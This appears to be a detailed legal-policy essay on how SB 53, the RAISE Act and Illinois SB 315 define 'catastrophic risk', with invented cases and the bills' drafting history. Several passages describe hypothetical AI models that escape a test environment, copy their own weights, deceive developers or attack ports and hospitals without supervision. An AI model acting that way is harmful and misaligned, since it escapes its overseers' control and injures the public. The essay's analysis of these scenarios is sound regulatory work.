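# Casualty and damage thresholds in frontier AI law: from risk categories to legal triggers

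## Risk categories in a scientific report and triggers in a statute

Frontier AI laws impose duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American states have enacted one: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three target "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies only if a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures are severity thresholds, the minimum number of casualties or dollars of loss that a harm must reach to fall within a legal definition.

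Scientists who assess frontier AI do not use casualty or damage thresholds. The International AI Safety Report, the best-known joint assessment, sorts possible harms by how they come about, whatever their size. A legislature could not simply enact that list, because it does not specify which company owes what to whom.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the Report in November 2023 to give policymakers a shared base of evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United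 States, where all three laws apply, is not one of those countries. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content.

The scientific report is meant to help with an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve fast while evidence about their harms arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. The report summarizes what researchers know about each risk and what they don't yet know, using evidence published before December 2025. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

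The February 2026 edition groups the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers people who turn AI to harmful ends, and has four risks: AI-generated content and criminal activity (scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover reliability challenges, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks result from the wide use of AI across society and the economy, and cover labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and a footnote in the edition distinguishes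 the two meanings.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Two shorter Key Updates appeared between the editions, and *Second key update* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the later one to November 2025. Nothing since February 2026 seems to have altered the three classes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still cites the February edition, with an access date of October 21, 2026. The UN's own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a separate preliminary report in July 2026. Its findings fall under seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Scientists can revise their categories whenever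 they find it useful without changing any company's legal duties.

Bengio and colleagues categorize risks without regard to severity. Their malfunctions category includes both an AI system that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers and loss of control, which some experts think could plausibly lead to human extinction. They describe severity in words, such as "extremely costly", and set no figure at which a harm starts to count.

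The report also does not identify who must answer for a harm. It lists the attribution of liability for AI agents, which are systems that act with limited human oversight, among the problems that policymakers have yet to solve. It sets out no consequences either. It describes companies' risk management as largely voluntary and notes that a small number of jurisdictions have begun to turn some of it into legal requirements, but it does not suggest which others should follow.

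### The parts of a legal trigger

A legal trigger is a condition in a statute that, once met, imposes a duty or penalty on a named party or grants it immunity. If the condition, the party or the consequence is missing, the sentence may still be good advice, but a court cannot apply it.

SB 53 contains some provisions that create legal duties and some that do not. (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the act in an online archive of AI legislation.) When a frontier developer makes a new frontier model available to others, it must publish a transparency report on its website. The condition is the release, the person bound is the developer, and the consequence is the duty to publish. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report to the state safety incidents that involve models below the frontier. This provision also specifies a condition and a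 person, but a developer who does not report an incident breaks no law.

A large developer must include in its transparency report a summary of its assessments of "catastrophic risk", the defined term that contains the casualty figures. Releasing the model triggers this duty, even if nobody has been harmed, and the figures determine what the developer must write about. The definition takes effect only through the duties that use the term, and it can set the subject of a report in one clause and form part of a condition in another.

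### Three state laws and the companies they reach

California acted first, and New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from its law. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amend it. Her memorandum objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments addressed the objection by bringing the act into line with California's. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

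| Law | Governor's signature | In force | Developers it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers |

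In Illinois, duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for audits and published safety frameworks.

These laws use training compute and revenue, not casualties, to decide which companies they cover. A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York impose duties on both groups, though the law firm Davis Polk finds that New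 York reserves the most significant ones for large developers. The law firm McDonald Hopkins writes in *Big tech, meet big oversight* that the Illinois act targets companies that meet both thresholds, and expects it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

These tests are practical because a company can tell from its own accounts and training plans whether the law applies, before anyone has argued about how dangerous the model is. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company can know its status before training begins and whether outsiders can verify it. The definition of catastrophic risk is not part of this review, so there is no similar routine for revisiting the thresholds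 of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

Computing power is only a proxy for a model's capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements now come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model use more computing power each time it answers. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its total, but not the computing power a finished model uses to answer. A model trained just under the threshold therefore stays outside the law, however capable it becomes with more time to reason and however many people it could hurt. The legislators acknowledged part of this problem in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

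The findings at the start of the act also show the source of the legislators' view of the danger. They cite the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, written by an expert group that Newsom had convened, for its principles and its evidence that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the act adopts key elements of that report.

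In finding (j), the legislators express concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The two categories match two of the classes in the International AI Safety Report, and the examples match three of its eight risks, with small differences of wording. The findings leave out systemic risks, and none of them treats lost jobs or weakened human autonomy as a danger to guard against. The shared vocabulary does not prove that the drafters worked from the Report, which the findings never cite. Finding (j) creates no duty, and its word "including" leaves the list of examples open. But the binding definition stays within the same two classes, so the law does not cover several of the Report's risks.

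### Biological weapons, from evidence to duty

The step from category to trigger is clearest for biological weapons, because both the scientists and the legislators single them out. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems can give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and troubleshoot laboratory errors. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

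How much this would help an attacker is less certain. Researchers test it with "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. A recent study found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies, with small and perhaps unrepresentative samples, found little or no help. Some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. The scientific report leaves open whether governments should restrict open biological tools or support them for their benefits.

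If a company's own tests suggest that its new model could guide a novice through part of this work, scientists can treat the result as one more piece of evidence. Before the company has any legal duty, legislators have to settle several questions that the scientists could leave open, starting with whom the law should bind. SB 53 binds the developer, though an attack would also involve the attacker, a supplier of synthetic DNA and perhaps a second company that built the model into a product.

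The legislators also had to define what kind of help counts. They chose "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, and excluded information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. They added the severity threshold and made a foreseeable and material risk sufficient, so that the law applies before any attack.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, comply with it, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. If it fails to do any of this, only California's Attorney General can sue, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

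Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. They treat some of the more adaptable tools as general-purpose AI, so their assessment covers the risk from those tools. SB 53 does not cover such a tool if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or if it is too specialised to be a foundation model, even if the tool's designs could cause an outbreak far above the severity threshold.

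According to Bengio and colleagues, the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons is in translating demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk. A test can establish that a model beats virologists at finding mistakes in a protocol, but researchers have no dependable way to use that result to estimate the chance that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury.

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds. In practice, a company measures what its model can do and decides which level of capability corresponds to more than 50 casualties.

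## The statutory definition of catastrophic risk, element by element

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come in the middle of one long sentence in SB 53, in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. A possible harm above either figure is not a catastrophic risk by itself. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a risk has to meet every one of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
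2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity will materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm is either more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or one of a few listed crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.
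7. The risk does not come from publicly available information, lawful federal activity, or a combination with other software to which the model made no material contribution.

Under the act, an incident must both involve one of the three kinds of behaviour and cause harm above the casualty or dollar threshold. Some summaries obscure this. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the thresholds as one item next to the three behaviours, so that the four look like alternatives. On that reading, a model that escaped its user's control for a minute would pose a catastrophic risk even where nobody could get hurt. The Forum also gives the thresholds as "50 or more" people and "at least $1 billion". The act sets them at more than 50 people and more than $1 billion, so an incident that kills exactly 50 people does not meet the casualty threshold.

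### A foreseeable and material risk

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material." In negligence law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it, and a court would probably start from that test. Under it, a developer that never tested its model for dangerous abilities could not defend itself by saying it did not know about them if a careful competitor would have tested for them.

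"Material" presumably excludes remote risks, but the act sets no minimum probability, and the risk does not have to be more likely than not. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of New York's act was stricter on this point because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

The definition requires a material chance of an incident above the severity threshold, which is different from a high expected death toll. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people in a single attack, and another is certain to contribute to 40 deaths in each of ten unrelated incidents. The expected toll is 100 deaths for the first model and 400 for the second. Yet if a 1% chance is material, only the first model can pose a catastrophic risk, because none of the second model's incidents kills more than 50 people.

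It is also unclear whether a developer should judge the risk before or after adding safeguards. A model might be able to help someone make a weapon while its filters block nearly every such request. The provisions on safety frameworks suggest assessing the model without safeguards first, because they require a large developer to describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and only then how it applies mitigations. But a company that says its product poses no such risk may mean the product with its filters on. The difference could matter in a lawsuit because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

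### What the developer did, and how much it contributed

The legislators defined only one of the four activities, deployment. It means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The other three activities cover what happens inside the company, so keeping a model private does not take a company outside the definition. A model still in training falls under development, an unreleased model that staff use for research falls under use, and a file of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on a server that thieves could reach falls under storage.

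All four are activities of a frontier developer. A bank that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model is not a frontier developer. Danger from the bank's product still counts, but only because the original developer made the model available to the bank.

The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it need not be the main cause. This wording suits weapons, where someone other than the developer always carries out the attack, but it leaves open how much contribution is material. If an attacker would have succeeded without the model, only two months later, a court that considered whether the harm would have happened anyway might find no material contribution, while a court that considered whether the model made the attack appreciably easier or faster might find one. Section 5(b) of SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its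 purposes, which favours the second, broader test.

### Counting people

The legislators used three different phrases for injury. A catastrophic risk involves "serious injury". Some of the incidents that a developer must report to the state involve "bodily injury", and the duty to warn an authority within 24 hours applies to an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". Courts usually presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. On that presumption, severe psychiatric harm could be a serious injury even though it is neither bodily nor physical. However, the drafters may not have intended the differences in wording.

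The phrase "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" could count deaths and serious injuries together, or it could require either more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries. An incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others would meet the threshold only on the first reading, because it harms 55 people in total but neither group exceeds 50.

The first reading is more natural because the phrase gives a single count after naming both kinds of harm. Under the other reading, an incident with 50 dead and 50 gravely injured would not qualify, which would be odd for an act about catastrophes. The liberal-construction clause also favors the first reading. A developer facing a penalty could still argue that a court should not punish it under the broader of two possible meanings.

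Casualties and dollars clearly do not add. An incident that injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property stays below both figures.

### Counting dollars

The act defines "property" as "tangible or intangible property", so data, trade secrets and money in a bank account count along with buildings and machines. Section 22757.16 excludes losses in the value of equity (ownership stakes in companies). If an attacker steals $200 million from a company and the attack also reduces its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts.

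The act does not mention business interruption, the income a company loses while it cannot operate. If an attack damages a factory and stops it for a month, the owner pays for repairs and loses a month's profit. The repairs plainly count as property damage, but it is less clear that the lost profit does, because the owner never had that money and insurers commonly treat lost income separately from property damage.

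Lost profit could arguably count because the definition covers "loss of" property as well as damage to it, and intangible property as well as tangible. A company locked out of its own systems has arguably lost them during the lockout. The legislators also excluded only one kind of financial loss, the loss of equity value, which suggests that other kinds count. The stronger argument seems to be that equity needed a special rule because shares are property and future sales are not. But excluding lost profit on that basis would leave out much of the harm from a cyberattack that halts hospitals or ports and destroys little.

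The act also raises smaller valuation problems. The equity rule does not mention bonds or cryptocurrencies, so their holders could claim that a crash in value was a loss of intangible property. The act does not specify whether deleted data should be valued at its replacement cost or its market price. It also does not require that the property belong to someone other than the developer. If a model copied its own weights to a server beyond the developer's reach, the developer might count as the victim of a loss above $1 billion, even though it would still have the original file and would have lost only exclusive control of the weights.

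### A single incident

The phrase "arising from a single incident" follows the words about property, with no comma before it. Courts often read a closing phrase like this as modifying only the nearest words before it. If a court did that here, the single-incident condition would apply to the $1 billion figure but not the casualty figure.

If the casualty figure did not require an incident, it would not require any of the three listed behaviours either, because they describe the incident. Any foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths over its lifetime, for example through poor medical advice, would then be a catastrophic risk. The legislators probably did not intend this, since their findings give examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

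Law firms read the "single incident" wording as covering both the casualty and dollar figures. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places "in a single incident" after both. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, about the New York act that borrowed California's wording, also describes harm from a single incident.

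Applying the condition requires deciding where one incident ends and the next begins, but the act does not define "incident". Thousands of copies of one model can run at once. If they attack a hundred companies in one night, the attacks could count as one incident because the model and the flaw are the same, or as a hundred because the victims are different. The choice can change the dollar damage per incident a hundredfold. Insurers and policyholders have long fought over the same problem with the word "occurrence".

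### The three kinds of behaviour

The act introduces the behaviours with "any of the following", and the list is closed, so a harm of any size that comes about in another way is outside the definition. Goodwin introduces them with "scenarios such as", as if they were examples.

The weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It has no condition about human oversight, so it can apply even when a person is in charge throughout. It does not cover firearms or conventional explosives. Because it covers only creation and release, a developer could argue that it excludes help with choosing a target or raising money.

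The clause on autonomous conduct requires that the model act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that its conduct be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Because of the word "no", any one of the three forms of human involvement, if meaningful, takes the conduct outside the clause. The clause does not specify which human must be involved, so a criminal who watches over the model's work seems to count as much as a security team would.

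Approving every step a model takes is surely meaningful human oversight, while typing one instruction on Friday and reading the results on Monday probably is not. Many arrangements fall in between, such as one where a person could stop the model at any time but never looks. These in-between cases will become more common as agents work for longer on their own.

The list of crimes omits arson, kidnapping and sabotage, and it includes fraud only as "theft by false pretense", meaning theft by lying to the owner. Murder also depends on state of mind, because criminal law distinguishes killing with intent or extreme recklessness from careless killing. To apply the clause, a court must imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human was thinking. If the imagined human made an honest mistake, the killing is not murder, and manslaughter is not on the list. A cyberattack does not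 require this comparison because the clause names it directly, but the act does not define the term.

The evasion clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", with no condition about crime or oversight. The verb is again hard to interpret. "Evading" fits a model that disables its monitoring or copies itself elsewhere, but it fits badly when a model merely misunderstands an instruction. SB 53's definition of reportable incidents expressly mentions deception and the evasion clause does not, so a model could presumably evade control without deceiving anyone.

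### What the act takes back out

The exclusion for public information covers a model's answers when the public could find the same content in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a library book. Without that limit, once one company released a model that gave out dangerous information, every other developer could claim the exclusion for the same content.

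"Substantially similar form" leaves room for dispute. A model may combine public facts from forty papers into one clear plan that was not itself public. The troubleshooting that Bengio and colleagues describe is even less similar to published material, because a textbook cannot diagnose a reader's failed experiment. The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not cover actions a model takes on its own.

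The exclusion for the federal government covers its "lawful activity". An American military strike planned with a frontier model could kill more than 50 people without being a catastrophic risk under the act, so long as the strike was lawful. The exclusion does not cover a state police force or a foreign army. It would be awkward for a California court to decide whether a federal operation was lawful. The court could avoid some of these decisions under section 5(d), which says the act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

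The last exclusion appears redundant. It removes harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Read literally, it covers harm that a model caused without materially contributing to it. The drafters presumably meant harm caused by the combination as a whole, as when a model writes a message to accompany malware that would have done the same damage without the message. But the main definition already requires the developer's activity to make a material contribution, and it is hard to think of a case where developing a model contributed materially to a harm but the model itself did not.

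### Six cases

Six invented cases show how the conditions work together.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a payment company and steal $2 billion of customers' money, with a gang member choosing the target and approving each step the model proposes. The loss is twice the threshold and comes from a single cyberattack, but it still seems to fall outside the definition because a human supervised the model throughout. The evasion clause does not seem to cover the theft either, because the model did what its user wanted. A lawyer might argue that the model escaped the developer's control because the developer forbids such use, but developers generally prohibit crime, so on that reading the oversight condition would exclude hardly anything. Excluding this theft is hard to reconcile with the legislators' own finding, which gives "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking"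 as an example of what worries them. The same theft would probably qualify if the gang had given the model one instruction and left it to run unsupervised.

A different group seriously injures 60 people with a model's help. If the model gave the group expert-level assistance in making a chemical weapon, the definition covers the case even though people directed the whole attack, unless the same information was publicly available in similar form. If the group used conventional explosives, the definition does not cover the case, even if the victims and the model's help were the same. The chemical attack would also fall outside the definition if ten of the 60 had only minor injuries, because the threshold is more than 50 people.

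In another hypothetical case, a rail operator puts a model in charge of signals. One night, with nobody on watch, the model misreads a sensor, and two trains collide, killing 80 people. The collision clearly meets the casualty threshold, and the model clearly acted without human oversight. But the incident fits nothing on the statute's list, because the model mounted no cyberattack, was not evading anyone, and made a mistake for which a human signaller would hardly be guilty of murder. Bengio and colleagues would class this as a malfunction, of a kind that the statute omits.

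Suppose a company leaves an agent running over a holiday, and the agent attacks a port's computers without being told to. Repairs cost $300 million, and importers and shops lose $1.5 billion in sales while the port is closed. The agent's behaviour qualifies, probably on two grounds, since it both carried out an attack and evaded its user's control. Whether the harm qualifies depends on whether losses from business interruption count. If only the repairs count, the total is less than a third of what the definition requires.

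Suppose next that an unreleased model escapes its developer's test environment and destroys records at 30 companies, at a cost of $40 million each. The lack of a release does not matter. The damage totals $1.2 billion if the break-ins count as one incident, but if they count as 30, none comes near the threshold. The evasion clause may support counting them as one, because under it the incident is the escape, and the model escaped only once. The cyberattack wording would make it easier to treat each break-in separately.

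In the final example, an unsupervised model attacks a hospital network, killing 20 patients, seriously injuring 35, and causing $700 million in damage to equipment and records. The incident meets the definition only if deaths and serious injuries are added together, for a total of 55. If they are counted separately, deaths, injuries and damage each fall below their thresholds, although most people would call the incident a catastrophe.

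In all six cases, the question would normally come up before the event, because the definition concerns a risk. When a developer writes its assessments, it has to judge whether such an incident is foreseeable, and so has to settle these points of interpretation itself.

### The same sentence in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois enacted SB 53's definition almost unchanged. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keep the same two figures, behaviours and exclusions. The definitions differ only in details such as writing "fifty" for "50". All three acts define property as tangible or intangible and disregard lost equity value. They also share the same ambiguities, so a developer that settles on a reading for one state can use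 it in the others until a court or regulator disagrees. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three acts "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard in practice.

New York's clause on models that evade control ends at "developer or user", exactly as California's does, and IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guides, restates it in the same way. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, mistakenly adds that the model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Those words would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular. They come from the bill's separate definition of a critical safety incident, where they apply to a model that deceives its developer. They aren't circular there because the act has already defined catastrophic risk.

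Wiley also shortens the oversight condition to "no human oversight", omitting "meaningful". Without that word, an attack would fall outside the act if a person had glanced at a screen once. The New York bill includes "meaningful".

The real differences lie in the provisions around the definition:

| Point | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures, behaviours, exclusions | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion; three behaviours; three exclusions | Same | Same |
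| Who is a frontier developer | Includes a company that intends to pass 10^26 operations | Same | No mention of intent |
| Handing over a model is not deployment if the main purpose is | Developing or evaluating it | Same | Researching, developing or evaluating it |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No general limit |
| Conflict with a federal contract | The act gives way | No such clause | No such clause |
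| Instruction to construe the act liberally | Yes | No | No |
| Definition for whistleblowers | Separate, with "foundation model" | No whistleblower section | Same definition, with "frontier model" |

Two of these could change the outcome of a close case. California's instruction to construe the act liberally supports a wider reading of "more than 50 people" or "loss of property", and lawyers in New York and Illinois would need other support for that reading. The missing reference to intent in Illinois affects when a company becomes a frontier developer. In California and New York, a company already is one if it has begun a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Illinois covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A company halfway through its first such run could argue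 that there is no frontier model yet, and so no developer whose activity could create a catastrophic risk.

New York's territorial limit is looser than it looks, since a model that people in New York use is operating there. The New York State Senate's bill also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, which Cooley describes as a public-private research partnership. The bill leaves the words "materially contribute" unchanged but states that a large developer may still assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk.

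Even where the operative words are the same, courts in California and New York have different material for interpreting them. California's findings describe catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and name loss of control as an example. New York's legislators copied the finding but ended it after "catastrophic risks". A lawyer trying to show the purpose of the evasion clause therefore has less legislative text to cite in New York than in California.

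### The whistleblower version

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The second definition is in section 1107 of the Labor Code, at the start of a chapter that protects employees who report dangers. It has the same figures and list of behaviours as the main definition, but uses "foundation model" wherever the main definition uses "frontier model".

The change removes the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, so the protection covers warnings about smaller models too. The company still has to be a frontier developer, and the employee's job has to include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The chapter also counts a theft of model weights that leads to property damage as a critical safety incident, while the main act requires death or bodily injury.

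The difference may be a drafting accident. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft gives the main definition with "large developer" and "foundation model", and a later Assembly analysis has "frontier developer" and "frontier model" instead. The Labor Code version combines the later term for the company with the earlier term for the model, as if someone had updated only half of it. But the Labor Code chapter's title refers to "AI Foundation Models", and its definitions include "foundation model" but not "frontier model", which makes the wording look more deliberate.

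Whatever the reason, a court would have to apply the words as enacted. SB 53 protects a safety researcher at a frontier developer who tells the Attorney General that one of the company's smaller models could help someone make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people, as long as the researcher reasonably believes this and the danger is specific and substantial. The company's published framework need not mention that model, because SB 53 requires the framework only for frontier models.

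## How the casualty and dollar figures changed from bill to bill

California, New York and Illinois now share one definition, but its figures changed several times between 2024 and 2026. The table lists the main versions by date.

| Version | Casualties | Financial harm | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No |
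| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion, in "rights in money or property" | No |
| SB 53, California, text of July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion, in "rights in money or property" | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, committee amendments of July 16, 2025 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
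| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 people | Same, with lost equity value excluded | One incident |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 people | Same as enacted SB 53 | One incident |
| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | More than 50 people | Same as enacted SB 53 | One incident |

The first two bills used the term "critical harm". SB 53 replaced it with "catastrophic risk".

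### SB 1047 and its veto

State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. According to a June 2024 California Assembly analysis, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill also would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

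Its severity threshold would therefore have helped determine which models a company could release. In SB 53, the threshold mostly determines which dangers a company must assess and describe. This difference makes the two bills' figures hard to compare, because a legislature may accept a lower threshold when its legal consequences are smaller.

The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024 already included a dollar figure. It was built around "hazardous capability" and set a threshold for each kind of harm. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon had to cause mass casualties. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, had to cause at least $500 million of damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and did $400 million of damage would not have qualified, because only the dollar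 damage counted. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model.

The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech describes a later version of SB 1047 that applied the same threshold, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damages, to all three causes. It also reports a fourth category, other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity", which left the list open. The hypothetical rail collision that kills 80 people falls outside SB 53's closed list, but under SB 1047 a lawyer could have argued that 80 deaths were comparable to mass casualties, whatever the cause.

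The bill did not define "mass casualties". Emergency planners use the phrase for an event with more victims than local services can treat, which in a rural county might mean a dozen. A judge could have adopted that meaning or required hundreds of deaths. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the later figure of 100 raised or lowered the casualty threshold, but the dollar threshold doubled.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people called the bill anything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian". Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it picked out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He did not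 discuss mass casualties or the $500 million figure, so his message gave the legislature no reason to change either.

### SB 53 from July to September 2025

By the summer of 2025, bills in both California and New York used thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion in damage, though New York's required at least 100 casualties and California's more than 100. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered SB 53 on July 16, and its analysis includes the July 8 text and a markup of the changes Wiener had agreed to make.

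The July 8 definition was broad even apart from its figures. The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so losses could accumulate over time. The model needed only one of four types of "dangerous capability". One was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human supervision. Another covered serious or violent felonies committed with "limited human intervention". The definition also applied to all of a covered developer's foundation models, including those trained below the computing threshold.

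The July 16 amendments halved the casualty figure. They also replaced damage to "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property, and defined property as tangible or intangible. The effect of the new property wording is uncertain. "Loss of" makes it clearer that theft counts, but the old phrase more naturally covered business income that a victim had a contractual right to receive.

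The larger cuts came later. When SB 53 returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) on September 11, the committee listed how the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Wiener had folded the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and added the exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and lost equity value. The bill no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct". It now counted a cyberattack only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, and it no longer covered foundation models below the computing threshold.

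Four invented cases show the combined effect, assuming a covered developer and a model above the computing threshold:

| Case | July 8 text | July 16 amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 70 people | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gang directs a model at every step of a $2 billion cyber theft | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An unsupervised model steals $6 million from each of 200 banks over three months | Yes | Yes | Only if the thefts count as one incident |
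| An unsupervised attack costs a company $200 million to repair and $1.5 billion in share value | Arguable | Arguable | No |

The lower casualty figure added incidents with 51 to 100 casualties. That matters for a chemical release or an attack on a hospital, but the range is fairly narrow, and harms that fall outside the definition for another reason are still excluded. The later cuts removed whole kinds of events, regardless of scale. For cybercrime, at least, the enacted definition is probably narrower than the July 8 text despite its lower casualty figure, because criminals who use a model as a tool usually supervise it to some degree, and online theft often consists of many modest losses.

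The two changes also came from opposite pressures. The committee presented its July package as strengthening the bill. The package included independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. By September, concessions had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, but the casualty figure stayed at 50.

### The reasons given for the figures

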